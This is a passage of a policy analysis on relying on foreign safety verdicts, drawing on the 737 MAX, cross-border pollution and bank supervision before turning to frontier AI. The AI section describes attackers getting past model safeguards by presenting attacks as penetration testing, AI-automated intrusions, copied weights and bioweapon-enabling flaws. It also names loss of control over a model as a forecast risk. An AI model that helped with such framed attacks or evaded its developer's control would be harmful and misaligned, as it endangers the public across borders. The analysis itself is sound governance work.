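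There are good reasons not to overstate the role of foreign pilot training and maintenance in the crashes. Both pilots on the Lion Air flight had flown Boeing 737s for more than 4,000 hours. Daniel Carey, then president of the union for American Airlines pilots, told Congress that it was presumptuous to claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air jet came from a repair shop in Florida, which had probably miscalibrated it. The FAA later revoked the shop's certificate.

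The approval also harmed Boeing and its customers financially. The MAX had become Boeing's best-selling aircraft. Lion Air alone had ordered 201 of them in 2011, as part of a $22 billion deal that was Boeing's largest at the time. From March 2019 airlines could not fly the MAX, and in Europe the ban lasted until January 2021. Boeing had to redesign the software and faced lawsuits and investigations around the world, while airlines had to rewire idle aircraft and retrain crews. Much of the financial harm therefore fell on the United States, which had approved the aircraft, although most of the people killed were not Americans.

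### What EASA checked and what it missed

EASA validated the MAX in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it. Under the procedures then in force, European engineers concentrated on the main new features they knew of, new difficulties in showing compliance, and differences between European and American rules. They looked closely at the engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the cockpit displays. According to EASA, nobody had told the agency clearly enough that MCAS was new or critical to safety.

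An authority that relies on another's review can save a lot of work by examining only a few subjects, but it needs good information to choose them. Boeing and the FAA had that information, or should have had it. The FAA didn't understand MCAS well, so EASA could have trusted the FAA's honesty completely and still missed the danger.

The original European validation covered unreliable airspeed readings and the rules on electrical wiring, but missed problems in both areas. After the crashes, EASA found that the airspeed procedure placed an excessive workload on pilots and that the stabiliser's wiring broke the rules on physical separation.

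### The order of the groundings

No major authority grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots, and EASA adopted the order the same day. The FAA warned that one bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash. Both regulators let their own citizens keep flying on the MAX, on the assumption that pilots who knew the procedure could use it.

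The main authorities reacted to the second crash in this order:

- On 11 March 2019, the day after the crash, China told its airlines to stop flying the aircraft. The FAA told other authorities that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS.
- On 12 March EASA suspended all MAX flights in Europe, including those by foreign airlines.
- On 13 March Canada banned the aircraft from its airspace, and the FAA followed later that day.

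The United States, where the aircraft was designed and approved, was therefore the last of the four to ground it. The FAA acted only a day after EASA, and both agencies gave much the same reason, that evidence had emerged of similarities between the crashes. The delay is therefore weak evidence of reluctance to act against a national manufacturer. Leaving the aircraft in service in the months after the Lion Air crash is harder to excuse, but EASA made the same judgement in that period, and it had no American manufacturer to protect.

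### What the later reviews found

In the spring of 2019 the FAA set up the joint review and invited nine foreign authorities to join, including those of Indonesia, China and the EU. Its members could make recommendations without reaching a consensus, and they submitted twelve in October. They wanted regulators to assess how each change affects the whole aircraft, and the FAA to get involved earlier and employ more experts on how people interact with machines. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, warned that as aircraft become more complex, meeting every rule does not necessarily make them safe. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among aviation authorities.

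EASA spent more than 20 months on its own investigation. It reviewed the changes to MCAS independently, and then searched the rest of the flight-control system for similar weaknesses. Its staff audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight-control computer, and its pilots flew the aircraft and tested failures in simulators. It found a number of problems beyond MCAS:

- A fault in one bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser without any command from the pilots. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service.
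- Boeing had not done suitable tests of how sensor failures would affect certain high-precision approaches to airports. EASA's own simulator tests were not fully reassuring, and it prohibited those approaches.
- Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice some autopilot problems within half a second. EASA required an allowance of a full second, which raised the minimum height for using the autopilot.
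- In some simulated failures, the result did not match what Boeing's documents had predicted.

Most of the other shortcomings were not immediately dangerous, but EASA concluded that the poor methods behind MCAS "were not an isolated case". It also got Boeing to agree to improvements after the aircraft's return, including a better source of angle-of-attack data for the new 737-10 and for jets already in service.

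Even this review depended partly on others. EASA needed Boeing's documents and engineering simulator. The pandemic limited access to the simulator, so for one type of failure EASA relied partly on tests by the American, Canadian and Brazilian authorities. But EASA now chose the questions and drew its own conclusions. Few countries that import aircraft have enough staff, or matter enough to Boeing, to do the same.

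### The pull of a home manufacturer

Besides passenger safety, the United States had an economic interest in the MAX. Boeing, a leading American exporter, was competing with the Airbus A320neo, a European jet that also offered more efficient engines. The House committee's staff described strong pressure inside Boeing to cut costs and keep to the schedule. A delay would have hurt the company, whereas the danger from MCAS was uncertain and mostly unknown to the FAA.

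The staff found several cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing after the agency's specialists had judged a design unsafe or non-compliant. These cases concerned Boeing airliners in general, so they do not prove that anyone overruled a warning about MCAS. A 2020 internal survey of the FAA's safety organisation suggests the problem went beyond a few decisions. Of the employees who responded, 43 percent thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49 percent believed it would not address safety concerns.

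A national interest in a manufacturer can also encourage caution, because foreign buyers will pay less for aircraft whose approval they distrust. But the gains from a quick approval are visible at once, while the loss of reputation comes only if something goes wrong. Foreign regulators are not always neutral either. EASA is Airbus's home authority, so a long EASA investigation of a Boeing jet could have benefited Airbus. EASA's detailed technical findings and its decision to let the aircraft fly again make this an unlikely motive for the review, but an importing state with a rival manufacturer still has its own reasons to be strict.

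### Did shared exposure fail, or did it work slowly?

On one reading, the MAX shows that a regulator can reach a lax verdict even when its own public shares the risk. American passengers were at risk from the start and American officials had the authority to examine MCAS, but the FAA approved the aircraft anyway. After the first crash the agency knew much more but kept the aircraft in service, and the people on the Ethiopian flight died as a result.

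On the other reading, exposure did have an effect, but a late one. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. Within ten days the Transportation Secretary had ordered an audit of the certification, and Congress had begun its own investigation. FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records a further official review in January 2020 and a plan in May 2020 to address the problems it identified. India responded much more narrowly to contaminated syrup, introducing a test for exports but not for medicine sold at home.

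The sequence of events doesn't show why the United States grounded the plane. The first crash killed no Americans and led to new instructions for pilots. The second killed eight Americans and led to a grounding, as one would expect if a regulator responds mainly to harm among its own people. But the second crash also revealed a pattern, and China, the EU and Canada had already stopped the flights before the FAA did, so Boeing was losing access to major markets whatever the FAA decided.

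The first reading is more convincing about the original approval, which matters most to a state deciding whether to rely on a verdict. The risk to Americans gave the FAA a motive to be careful, but the agency lacked the knowledge and staff to act on it, and commercial pressure discouraged caution. The second reading is more convincing about the response to the crashes. A government whose citizens will keep flying in an aircraft has a strong reason to make sure the repair works, and the United States did far more than reassure foreign customers, though the correction came too late for the passengers on the two flights.

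### Validation after the MAX

As of 2026, the FAA and EASA still rely on each other's approvals, and their agreement limits what the importing authority may examine when it validates one. EASA checks entirely new aircraft types more fully, but the MAX was a new version of an existing type. MCAS should have qualified for closer review as a novel feature, but only if someone had described it accurately to EASA. An importing authority that only suspects a problem may still have to argue for the right to investigate it.

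## Do regulators become laxer when the harm falls abroad?

To test step 2 of the argument, that exposure at home makes a regulator careful, researchers need many decisions by similar authorities, some that hurt people at home and others that hurt people elsewhere. The MAX can't show whether the FAA would have been more careless with an aircraft that only foreigners flew on, because there is no such aircraft to compare it with. Rivers and banks do allow such comparisons. A river carries pollution away from the people whose government allowed it, and an international bank can have its depositors in one country and its shareholders in another. In both fields, authorities have tended to be more lenient when outsiders would bear the harm. But the best-measured effects on rivers are small, and the bank evidence suggests that leniency also depends on who gains from it.

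### Rivers that cross national borders

A town that treats its sewage pays for the treatment, but much of the benefit goes to people downstream. If those people live in another country, the upstream government has little reason of its own to require treatment. Economists call it free riding when a government leaves such a cost to others.

*International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (Sigman, 2001) looked for free riding by comparing pollution on international rivers with pollution on rivers that stay within one country, using station readings from a UN monitoring programme. The pollutant was organic waste such as sewage, which can travel far enough downstream to do harm well beyond a border. Sigman concluded that free riding may substantially increase pollution in international rivers. *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation* (Grant and Langpap,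 2026) summarises the result as 40 percent more pollution where rivers leave a country.

The 40 percent figure is less reliable than it looks, because Sigman's estimates are sensitive to country effects, which give each country its own baseline so that the analysis compares rivers within the same country. Without country effects, international rivers might look dirtier only because the countries that share rivers differ from those that don't. But Sigman (2002) points out in *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* that including them may hide some real free riding, for instance if governments have to set one pollution policy for the whole country and can't treat particular rivers differently.

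The UN data are also sparse. Of 291 stations that reported this kind of pollution, 96 were on rivers that cross or form a border, and European countries supplied a disproportionate share of the readings. Upstream countries have a motive to report their cleaner stretches, and downstream countries their dirtier ones. Even in Europe's own monitoring network, Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn (2014) found that countries reported less monitoring in river basins under heavier environmental pressure between 1965 and 2005. A state that relies on a foreign safety verdict faces a similar problem if the approving state decides what to measure and what to pass on.

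Sigman also used the UN data to test whether trade between neighbours reduces free riding. Rivers were slightly cleaner where the countries sharing them traded more with each other, mainly outside the EU. This only weakly supports the idea that countries treat each other better when they have more to lose from a dispute.

### American states that took over water permits

The United States provides a cleaner test. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the federal government sets standards for what factories and sewage works may discharge, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can authorise a state to issue and enforce the permits. States took over in different years, so Sigman (2004), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, could compare the water at the same spot before and after the state upstream gained control. Comparing each of about 500 stations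 with itself over time removes the lasting differences between places that complicate the international comparison. State agencies took fewer than 1 percent of the measurements, so they had little opportunity to make their own results look better.

Sigman combined five common pollutants into an index of water quality. Downstream of a state that ran its own permits, the index was 4 percent lower than elsewhere. The average score was about 60, good enough for fishing but not quite for swimming, so the drop was about 2.5 points. Using earlier estimates of what Americans would pay for cleaner rivers, Sigman put the cost to people downstream at $17 million in 1983. Where a river formed the border between two states, the index was 6 percent lower, but this result did not hold up in other versions of the analysis.

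States had this freedom even though a federal agency was supposed to supervise them. In 1995 the states carried out 81 percent of inspections under the Act, and the limits in their permits for similar sewage works varied by several orders of magnitude. EPA can in principle take away a state's authority, but when Arkansas refused to apply federal limits to its municipal sewage works, the regional EPA office called taking back the programme "an unrealistic option". A country that relies on a foreign safety verdict can withdraw its acceptance, but that threat may be just as weak if carrying it out would be expensive.

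Dirty water is only indirect evidence about regulators, since it could have other causes. Grant and Langpap therefore measured both water quality and what regulators did. They compared stretches of river within 50 miles of where the river leaves a state with stretches further inside the same state, using randomly chosen sampling sites so that officials could not keep the monitoring away from bad water. In the stretches near the border, water quality was 3.5 percent worse, oversight of polluting firms was 38 percent weaker, and conservation programmes were 9 percent weaker. But Gray and Shadbegian, cited by Sigman, found that paper mills polluted more when out-of-state residents stood to gain more of the benefit of pollution control, with no matching difference in how often officials monitored the mills.

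Grant and Langpap estimate that local environmental groups offset between 6 and 40 percent of the shortfall, depending on the outcome. These groups often work across a whole river basin, sampling water, checking permits and sometimes going to court. Outsiders with no official power can therefore do some of the checking that a regulator neglects, provided they can take their own samples.

The American results support step 2, but pollution differs from the harm a safety verdict is meant to prevent. An official who is lenient with a factory near the border can be almost certain that someone downstream will get dirtier water, and can relax the limits a little at a time, whereas an official who approves a drug, an aircraft or an AI model usually expects no disaster. The people upstream also escape the pollution completely, while the approving state's own people normally use the products it approves.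 Medicines made only for export are closer to the river case than thalidomide or the MAX.

### Dams

Building a dam resembles giving a safety verdict more than tolerating a little extra sewage does, because a government decides on one large project at a time. An irrigation dam takes water that people downstream would have used. A hydroelectric dam returns most of the water to the river, but it changes the timing and temperature of the flow and blocks fish and sediment. Ethiopia and Egypt have quarrelled over the downstream effects of an Ethiopian dam.

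Olmstead and Sigman (2014), in *Damming the Commons*, mapped 4,594 large dams in 381 of the world's major river basins. They divided each basin into smaller drainage areas, split these at national borders, and counted the dams in each piece. They adjusted for country and river basin, which let them compare parts of the same basin with different numbers of foreign countries downstream. This design avoids selective monitoring because it covers every location and a large dam is hard to hide.

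Dams were more common in areas upstream of a foreign country. In some versions of the analysis, the effect was weaker right at the border, where the neighbour can share in a dam's benefits as well as its costs. Olmstead and Sigman argue that a government weighs a project's costs and benefits, and approves more projects when it leaves out part of the cost. They do not argue that governments look for sites from which they can export harm. A drug or AI regulator could become laxer in the same way, without ill will towards foreigners and perhaps without noticing.

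The researchers also found suggestive evidence that water treaties and finance from international lenders reduce free riding. Countries that already get on well may be more likely to sign treaties, so it is hard to tell how much the treaties themselves helped.

### When Chinese officials had to answer for border pollution

In the mid-2000s, China's central government began to judge local officials for promotion partly on chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution, at monitoring stations along local rivers. Some stations were at provincial boundaries, where officials had previously had little reason to care about pollution. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015), in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders*, found that this kind of pollution then fell at the boundaries. This strengthens the case that incentives caused the earlier neglect, since the promotion criteria had changed while the rivers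 and borders had not.

Kahn and colleagues found no improvement in pollutants that the central government had not targeted, including heavy metals. He, Wang and Zhang similarly found that officials were strict with factories just upstream of a monitoring station and neglected those just downstream, whose pollution the station could not detect.

Foreign governments trying to hold an approving state accountable for its safety verdicts would face the same problem. If they judged an AI regulator by a fixed set of published tests, it would have reason to focus on the dangers those tests cover and overlook others. They also could not do what Beijing did, because no authority stands above national regulators and decides their promotions.

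### Who gains when a weak bank stays open

A bank supervisor's decision involves a gamble, so it resembles a safety verdict more closely than a discharge permit does. When a bank gets into trouble, the supervisor can close it or arrange a rescue at once, or let it carry on in the hope that it recovers. Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2014), in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, built a simple model of this choice and tested it on banks from the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

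In their numerical example, a bank has assets worth 1, funded by 0.90 from depositors and other lenders and 0.10 from shareholders. If the supervisor closes it now, everyone gets their money back. If the supervisor waits and the bank recovers, the assets grow to 1.085. The lenders still receive only the 0.90 they are owed, so the whole gain of 0.085 goes to the shareholders. If the supervisor waits and the bank fails, the lenders lose 0.90 and the shareholders lose 0.10. The failure also costs the wider economy 0.50, for instance because firms that borrowed from the bank lose their source of credit, which brings the total loss to 1.50.

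A supervisor who counts all these gains and losses should wait only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. If G is the gain from recovery, L is the loss from failure and q is the probability of failure, the two are equal when

(1 − q) × G = q × L, which gives q = G / (G + L).

For a purely domestic bank this is 0.085 / 1.585, or 5.4 percent. The supervisor should step in once the chance of failure exceeds that level. But a national supervisor who counts only domestic gains and losses will use different values of G and L when some of the people affected live abroad.

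| Who is abroad | Gain at home if the bank recovers | Loss at home if it fails | Highest chance of failure the supervisor accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.085 | 1.50 | 5.4% |
| Half of depositors | 0.085 | 1.05 | 7.5% |
| Half of borrowers | 0.085 | 1.25 | 6.4% |
| Half of shareholders | 0.0425 | 1.45 | 2.8% |
| Half of each group | 0.0425 | 0.75 | 5.4% |

Foreign depositors and borrowers make a bank's supervisor more lenient, because shareholders at home keep the whole gain from waiting to act while foreigners bear part of the loss. Foreign shareholders make the supervisor stricter, because part of that gain then goes abroad. If half of every group is abroad, the gain and the loss at home both fall by half, so the supervisor acts at the same point as for a domestic bank. The same is true of any other foreign share, as long as it is equal across the three groups.

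The model's predictions depend on shareholders receiving most of the gain from waiting. If closing a bank itself caused losses for depositors, the predictions could change or even reverse. The supervisor does not have to weigh everyone at home equally for the predictions to hold. A supervisor who favours shareholders will be more lenient overall, but will still respond to foreign deposits and foreign ownership in the same directions, as long as they give each group some weight.

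In the model, a verdict is likely to be lax when the harm falls abroad and the gain stays at home. The Indian opioid exports fit this pattern well, since the profits went to Indian firms and the pills to West Africa. Aircraft fit it less well, because foreign airlines and passengers also benefit from a new jet. This suggests that the argument about frontier AI should take into account who benefits as well as where the harm would fall. If foreigners received as large a share of an AI model's benefits as of its dangers, an approving state that considered only its own people would, in principle, set the right safety standard. A national regulator could even be too strict from the world's point of view, for instance by refusing a drug for a disease that is common only in other countries.

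### What happened to 55 banks in the crisis

To test the predictions, Beck and colleagues collected data on government interventions in 55 banks across 15 countries between 2007 and 2009. They measured how far each supervisor had let a bank deteriorate by the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The price, called the spread, is an annual charge on the amount insured, so a spread of 400 basis points means 4 percent a year. Investors demand a higher spread when they think default is more likely, so a high spread at the time of intervention suggests that the supervisor waited too long. The researchers used the spread from three days before the intervention, because by the day itself the price might already reflect an expected rescue.

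The spread at which supervisors intervened averaged 417 basis points, but ranged from 52 to 3,626 across banks. As the model predicted, supervisors intervened later in banks with more foreign deposits and assets, and earlier in banks with more foreign shareholders. Each additional percentage point of foreign deposits or assets was associated with a spread about 0.8 to 1.3 percent higher, and each point of foreign shareholding with a spread about 0.8 to 1 percent lower. On these estimates, a bank with 20 points more foreign deposits than an otherwise similar bank would have had a spread about a fifth higher at intervention.

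Iceland's three big banks were among those with the highest spreads. They held large foreign assets and deposits, while Icelanders owned almost all their shares. They had collected many of the deposits through foreign branches. The home country supervises a branch because it is part of the parent bank, whereas the host country supervises a subsidiary because it is a separate company. Foreign supervisors therefore had little information about the Icelandic branches and even less power to act. Beck and colleagues attribute the late intervention partly to these incentives, but also to Icelandic regulators' lack of strength and competence.

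EU banking rules created something close to reliance on foreign safety verdicts. Since the early 1990s, a bank licensed in one EU country has been able to open branches in the others if it meets common minimum standards. The model implies that this is reasonable when the foreign branches are small compared with the parent, because the home supervisor then weighs nearly all the gains and losses, but that it becomes more dangerous as the foreign business grows. By the same reasoning, a country should be more wary of a foreign safety verdict when most of the product's users are outside the country that approved it.

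The evidence fits the theory but doesn't settle the matter. The sample is small, and the simple correlations between foreign business and leniency are weak. The pattern is statistically significant only when the researchers adjust for factors such as the bank's size, state ownership and whether the intervention came before or after Lehman Brothers collapsed. It also fades when they use spreads from two weeks before the intervention, though they argue that those spreads may not yet have reflected the final deterioration. The sample mixes banks on the edge of collapse with much sounder ones such as BNP Paribas, which had one of the lowest spreads, so a low spread need not mean an unusually alert supervisor. But when Beck and colleagues added 40 banks that had received no intervention, they found that foreign ownership made intervention more likely and foreign deposits and assets made it less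 likely, which is consistent with the model.

Bank supervisors in the crisis could recognise the danger they faced, and market prices gave them a daily estimate of it. An authority assessing a frontier model would have no comparable price and no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the odds. It might miss the danger entirely, as the FAA did with MCAS. On the other hand, an AI catastrophe might be so large that the losses at home alone would justify great caution, depending on the approving state's risk threshold. The bank results are therefore a better guide to the direction in which foreign harm would push an AI regulator than to the size of the effect.

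### Cooperation between bank supervisors

If national bank supervisors neglect harm abroad, sharing information or handing decisions to a joint authority might help. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many supervisors had signed agreements to share information and had set up joint groups to oversee particular banks. These arrangements did little once a bank was failing. Fortis, a Belgian bank, took part in the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN Amro in 2007 although it already had solvency problems. Belgian and Dutch supervisors then argued about which should lead. When Fortis got into serious trouble in 2008, a joint rescue failed to calm the markets, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg each dealt with their own part of the bank.

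Cooperation between supervisors has worked better in ordinary times. Beck (2025) reviews studies that measured a bank's stability by how close it was to default and how badly its shares did when markets were under stress. Banks that operated in several countries were more stable when their supervisors cooperated more, but this held only for the smaller banks. The benefit came from less risky lending, while the banks' capital changed little. An outsider can read a bank's capital from its accounts but can't easily judge the quality of its loans, so sharing information about loans should help most. Cooperation might also help with pre-release testing of AI models, since much of what matters about a model is hard to see from outside.

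The largest banks showed no such improvement. Supervisors may find them too complex to oversee, or may be unwilling to let them fail. Large banks also have more ways to move risk elsewhere. A study examined banking groups from 47 home countries with subsidiaries in 116 host countries from 1995 to 2019, as supervisors signed more agreements with each other. When a group's home supervisor began to cooperate more closely with some host countries, the group's subsidiaries in other countries lent more, borrowed more heavily and moved closer to default. These changes were smaller in countries that had strict supervision or were part of the cooperation themselves.

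The additional lending did some good in the countries that received it. Much of it went to sound firms that the banks already knew, and those firms invested more and earned higher profits. But a similar shift in AI would be more worrying. If several states agreed on strict safety verdicts, a developer might train or release its riskiest models in a state outside the agreement, and a catastrophe there could still reach the states that had agreed.

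A joint authority can do more than an agreement to cooperate. In 2014 the euro area put its larger banks under a common supervisor, the Single Supervisory Mechanism. Banks that expected to come under it reduced their lending and built up capital, compared with banks below the size threshold. Later research found that banks under the common supervisor lent less to very risky firms and more to firms with no record of missed payments. These studies suggest that a supervisor with real powers can affect even large banks, but they compare banks within one region, so they can't show what a worldwide supervisor would achieve.

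A common supervisor also has disadvantages. Beck and colleagues point out that it may know less about a bank than the national authority does, and so make mistakes even with the right incentives. It can correct only for harm inside its own territory, and when they wrote, several of Europe's biggest banks did much of their business outside Europe. Countries also have to accept common decisions that may suit none of them perfectly. Beck and colleagues conclude that a joint authority is most worthwhile when failures do a lot of damage across borders and the countries are fairly similar. The pattern of cooperation among 93 countries between 1995 and 2013 was consistent with this. Frontier AI may well meet the first condition, but governments that disagree about how much risk to tolerate would find a common safety verdict harder to accept.

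### Small countries with large foreign banks

The countries that most need cooperation between bank supervisors benefit least from it. In 2017 the Italian bank UniCredit had 24 percent of the banking market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, but its Bosnian subsidiary made up only 0.4 percent of the group's balance sheet. The subsidiary's failure would have been serious for Bosnia but minor for the home supervisor, which oversees the whole group. Many other small countries in central and south-eastern Europe depend on western European banks in the same way. Beck writes that working with such a country is "an afterthought" for the home supervisor.

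Small countries often respond by ring-fencing, which means requiring an international bank's local subsidiary to keep enough money of its own in the country to survive if the parent gets into difficulty. This protects depositors, but the group can no longer move that money to where it is most useful.

Countries that import all their frontier AI could be in a position like Bosnia's. A foreign regulator could neglect them without being hostile or generally careless, simply by giving its limited time to larger markets, whose complaints could hurt the developer more. But a Bosnian supervisor can at least order a subsidiary in Bosnia to hold more capital. A country whose people use an AI model over the internet may have nothing comparable within its borders to protect, and restricting local use would not stop people elsewhere from misusing the model against it.

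## Where would the harm from a lax verdict on a frontier AI model fall?

According to step 4 of the argument, the harm from a frontier AI model crosses borders. So does the harm from drugs and aircraft, as thalidomide and the 737 MAX showed. AI would differ from drugs and aircraft if a state could reject another country's safety verdict and still be in danger from the model.

### What a refusal achieves

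When EASA suspended 737 MAX flights in March 2019, it closed European airspace to the aircraft, so no MAX could crash there with passengers aboard. Importers in The Gambia can't get Indian medicines through customs without a clean test report. In both cases, a dangerous product has to enter the country before it can hurt anyone there.

A state can also ban an AI model, by forbidding hospitals, banks and ministries to use it and ordering internet providers to block it. A ban protects people from the harms of using the model, such as bad medical advice or faulty code, but not from someone abroad who uses it to break into their computers or design a pathogen, or from a model that its own developer can no longer control. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would therefore put economic pressure on an uncertified state but do little to protect the states that imposed it.

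A ban could even leave a country worse off, because defenders use AI too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports remarks prepared for 3 November 2026, in which the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. The team behind Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. A country that kept a strong model from its own defenders while attackers elsewhere went on using it would lose protection and gain little.

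Harm could spread beyond the approving state by four routes, which differ in how much a developer or government can do once something has gone wrong.

| Route | Who is exposed | How quickly | Can the release be undone? | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a model on the developer's servers | Anyone a user chooses to target | Hours | Mostly, by blocking users or withdrawing the model | Has occurred |
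| Misuse of a model that others have copied | The same people, with no developer watching | Hours | No | Has occurred with openly released models |
| Pathogen designed with AI help | Anyone it can infect | Days to months | No | Forecast |
| Loss of control over a model | Unclear, perhaps anyone whose systems it can reach | Unknown | Only while someone can shut down every copy | Forecast |

### Misuse over the internet

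Developers run most commercial frontier models on their own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. A person in one country can therefore use a model from a second country against a bank in a third. The bank's government may have no dealings with either of the other two countries.

Attacks of this kind became common in the autumn of 2026, and many of them involved a free program called Artex. It is designed for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its network and report the weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents turn it into commands and carry them out. Artex works with almost any language model the user connects to it. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an alert from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which found that some attackers, who needed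 little technical skill, had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

A Chinese security engineer had published Artex that summer, and the attackers whose copies the FBI examined mostly ran it on Chinese models. The known victims were in many other places:

- In South Korea, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions, according to the text of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026).
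- Attackers who compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. Microsoft attributed that attack to groups backed by the Chinese state.
- The European Commission noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October. It reportedly disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days, as Martin (2026) reported in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*. The Commission found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data.

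National authorities reported a wider rise, though they differed in how directly they linked it to AI. In Japan, businesses reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to privacy regulator figures in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The figures do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of the attacks used AI, but the share is uncertain.

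The American evidence is more explicit about AI but less precise about numbers. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October, with targets that included government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure, but it gave no count of incidents. A few days earlier, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

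On 3 November, Britain's NCSC warned that an unprecedented rise in attacks was coming, though experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses. On 24 November, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But it added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is serious but far from catastrophic.

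These attacks show that the route exists. They are weaker evidence about lax verdicts, since nobody had to approve Artex before its author published it. China does require a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI model to the public, and the FBI found that attackers favoured models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek partly because they saw no sign of safeguards when someone described the work as penetration testing. But the FBI's finding doesn't show what Chinese officials had examined or what risk they had accepted. The reports also don't show that people in China escaped harm, because they come mostly from authorities and companies elsewhere, which may know little about Chinese victims.

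If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can respond to misuse by closing accounts, strengthening the safeguards or switching the model off. This works less well against people who hide their identities. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal credentials for AI models, then using the stolen access to hunt for more credentials. The NCSC also mentioned illegal resellers of access. Still, this is the easiest of the four routes to close, because a developer can cancel a stolen credential once it notices the theft, although that doesn't recover data attackers have already taken.

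### Weights that anyone can copy

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge and alter it to weaken its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, and a thief could steal unpublished ones.

The history of Artex illustrates how hard it is to recall software that people can copy. Its author removed it from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 8 October, after reports of abuse. ThreatRoundup (2026), a security news site, relays a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to legitimate researchers, and Artex is a much smaller program than a frontier model, which needs expensive hardware to run. But recalling a published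 model would face the same obstacle, because its developer could not delete other people's copies.

A state that approves the open release of a model also decides for every other state, and it can't reverse that decision if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested. Drug companies could at least stop making thalidomide and pull it from pharmacies, and airlines could stop flying the 737 MAX.

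On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, write that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one.

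The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that any firm could download and run on its own hardware. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a new model as free of the risk of export controls. The US government later reversed its ban on Fable 5.

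Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the three announcements as responses to the American order. The order could plausibly explain their timing and marketing, but no one could have developed GLM-5.2 in a day. Graylin and Rosenwasser are also arguing against export controls, and they don't compare the new models' capabilities with those of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The episode does show that a government could get two models withdrawn within its own jurisdiction while developers elsewhere kept releasing theirs.

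The harm from a lax verdict is only the harm it adds to what attackers could already do. If they can already download a model that is nearly as useful to them, approving another adds little. Chinese open models accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In late 2024, they accounted for less than 2 percent of its traffic. The attackers that the FBI studied seem to have wanted a cheap, capable and permissive model more than the best one available. A strict verdict matters most for a model that is well ahead of anything people can download. Even then, it may only delay the danger until another developer catches up, though defenders could use the delay to fix their systems.

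An open model might also reach the public without a safety verdict from any state. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests offering open-source developers free evaluations to bring them under regulation without high costs.

Stolen weights would have much the same effect as published ones, except that no government would have agreed to the release. An authority could reach a sound verdict about a model on the developer's servers and still misjudge the developer's security. Amazon described large-scale theft of credentials, which give temporary access to a model. Theft of a frontier model's weights would be worse, because the developer could not cancel the thief's access.

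### Pathogens designed with AI help

A cyberattack reaches the systems the attacker targets and others connected to them. A contagious pathogen can spread to people the attacker never thought about. If someone used a model to help design one, the outbreak could start in a country that had nothing to do with the model and spread to countries that had banned it. How badly each country suffered would depend far more on its travel links and the quality of its health care than on whether it had accepted the safety verdict.

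Better safeguards could stop the next user from getting the same help, but would not remove instructions someone had already saved or stop a pathogen already in circulation. Doctors might take weeks to recognise the outbreak as deliberate, and investigators might never find out which model the attacker had used.

There is evidence that safeguards against this kind of misuse can be weak. Britain's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, though all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. CEPA's description of the flaws is probably too strong, since an attacker who got past the safeguards would still need correct answers from the model, as well as materials, equipment and laboratory skill. But if OpenAI had released the model with serious flaws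 of this kind, Britain could not have protected itself by telling Britons not to use it.

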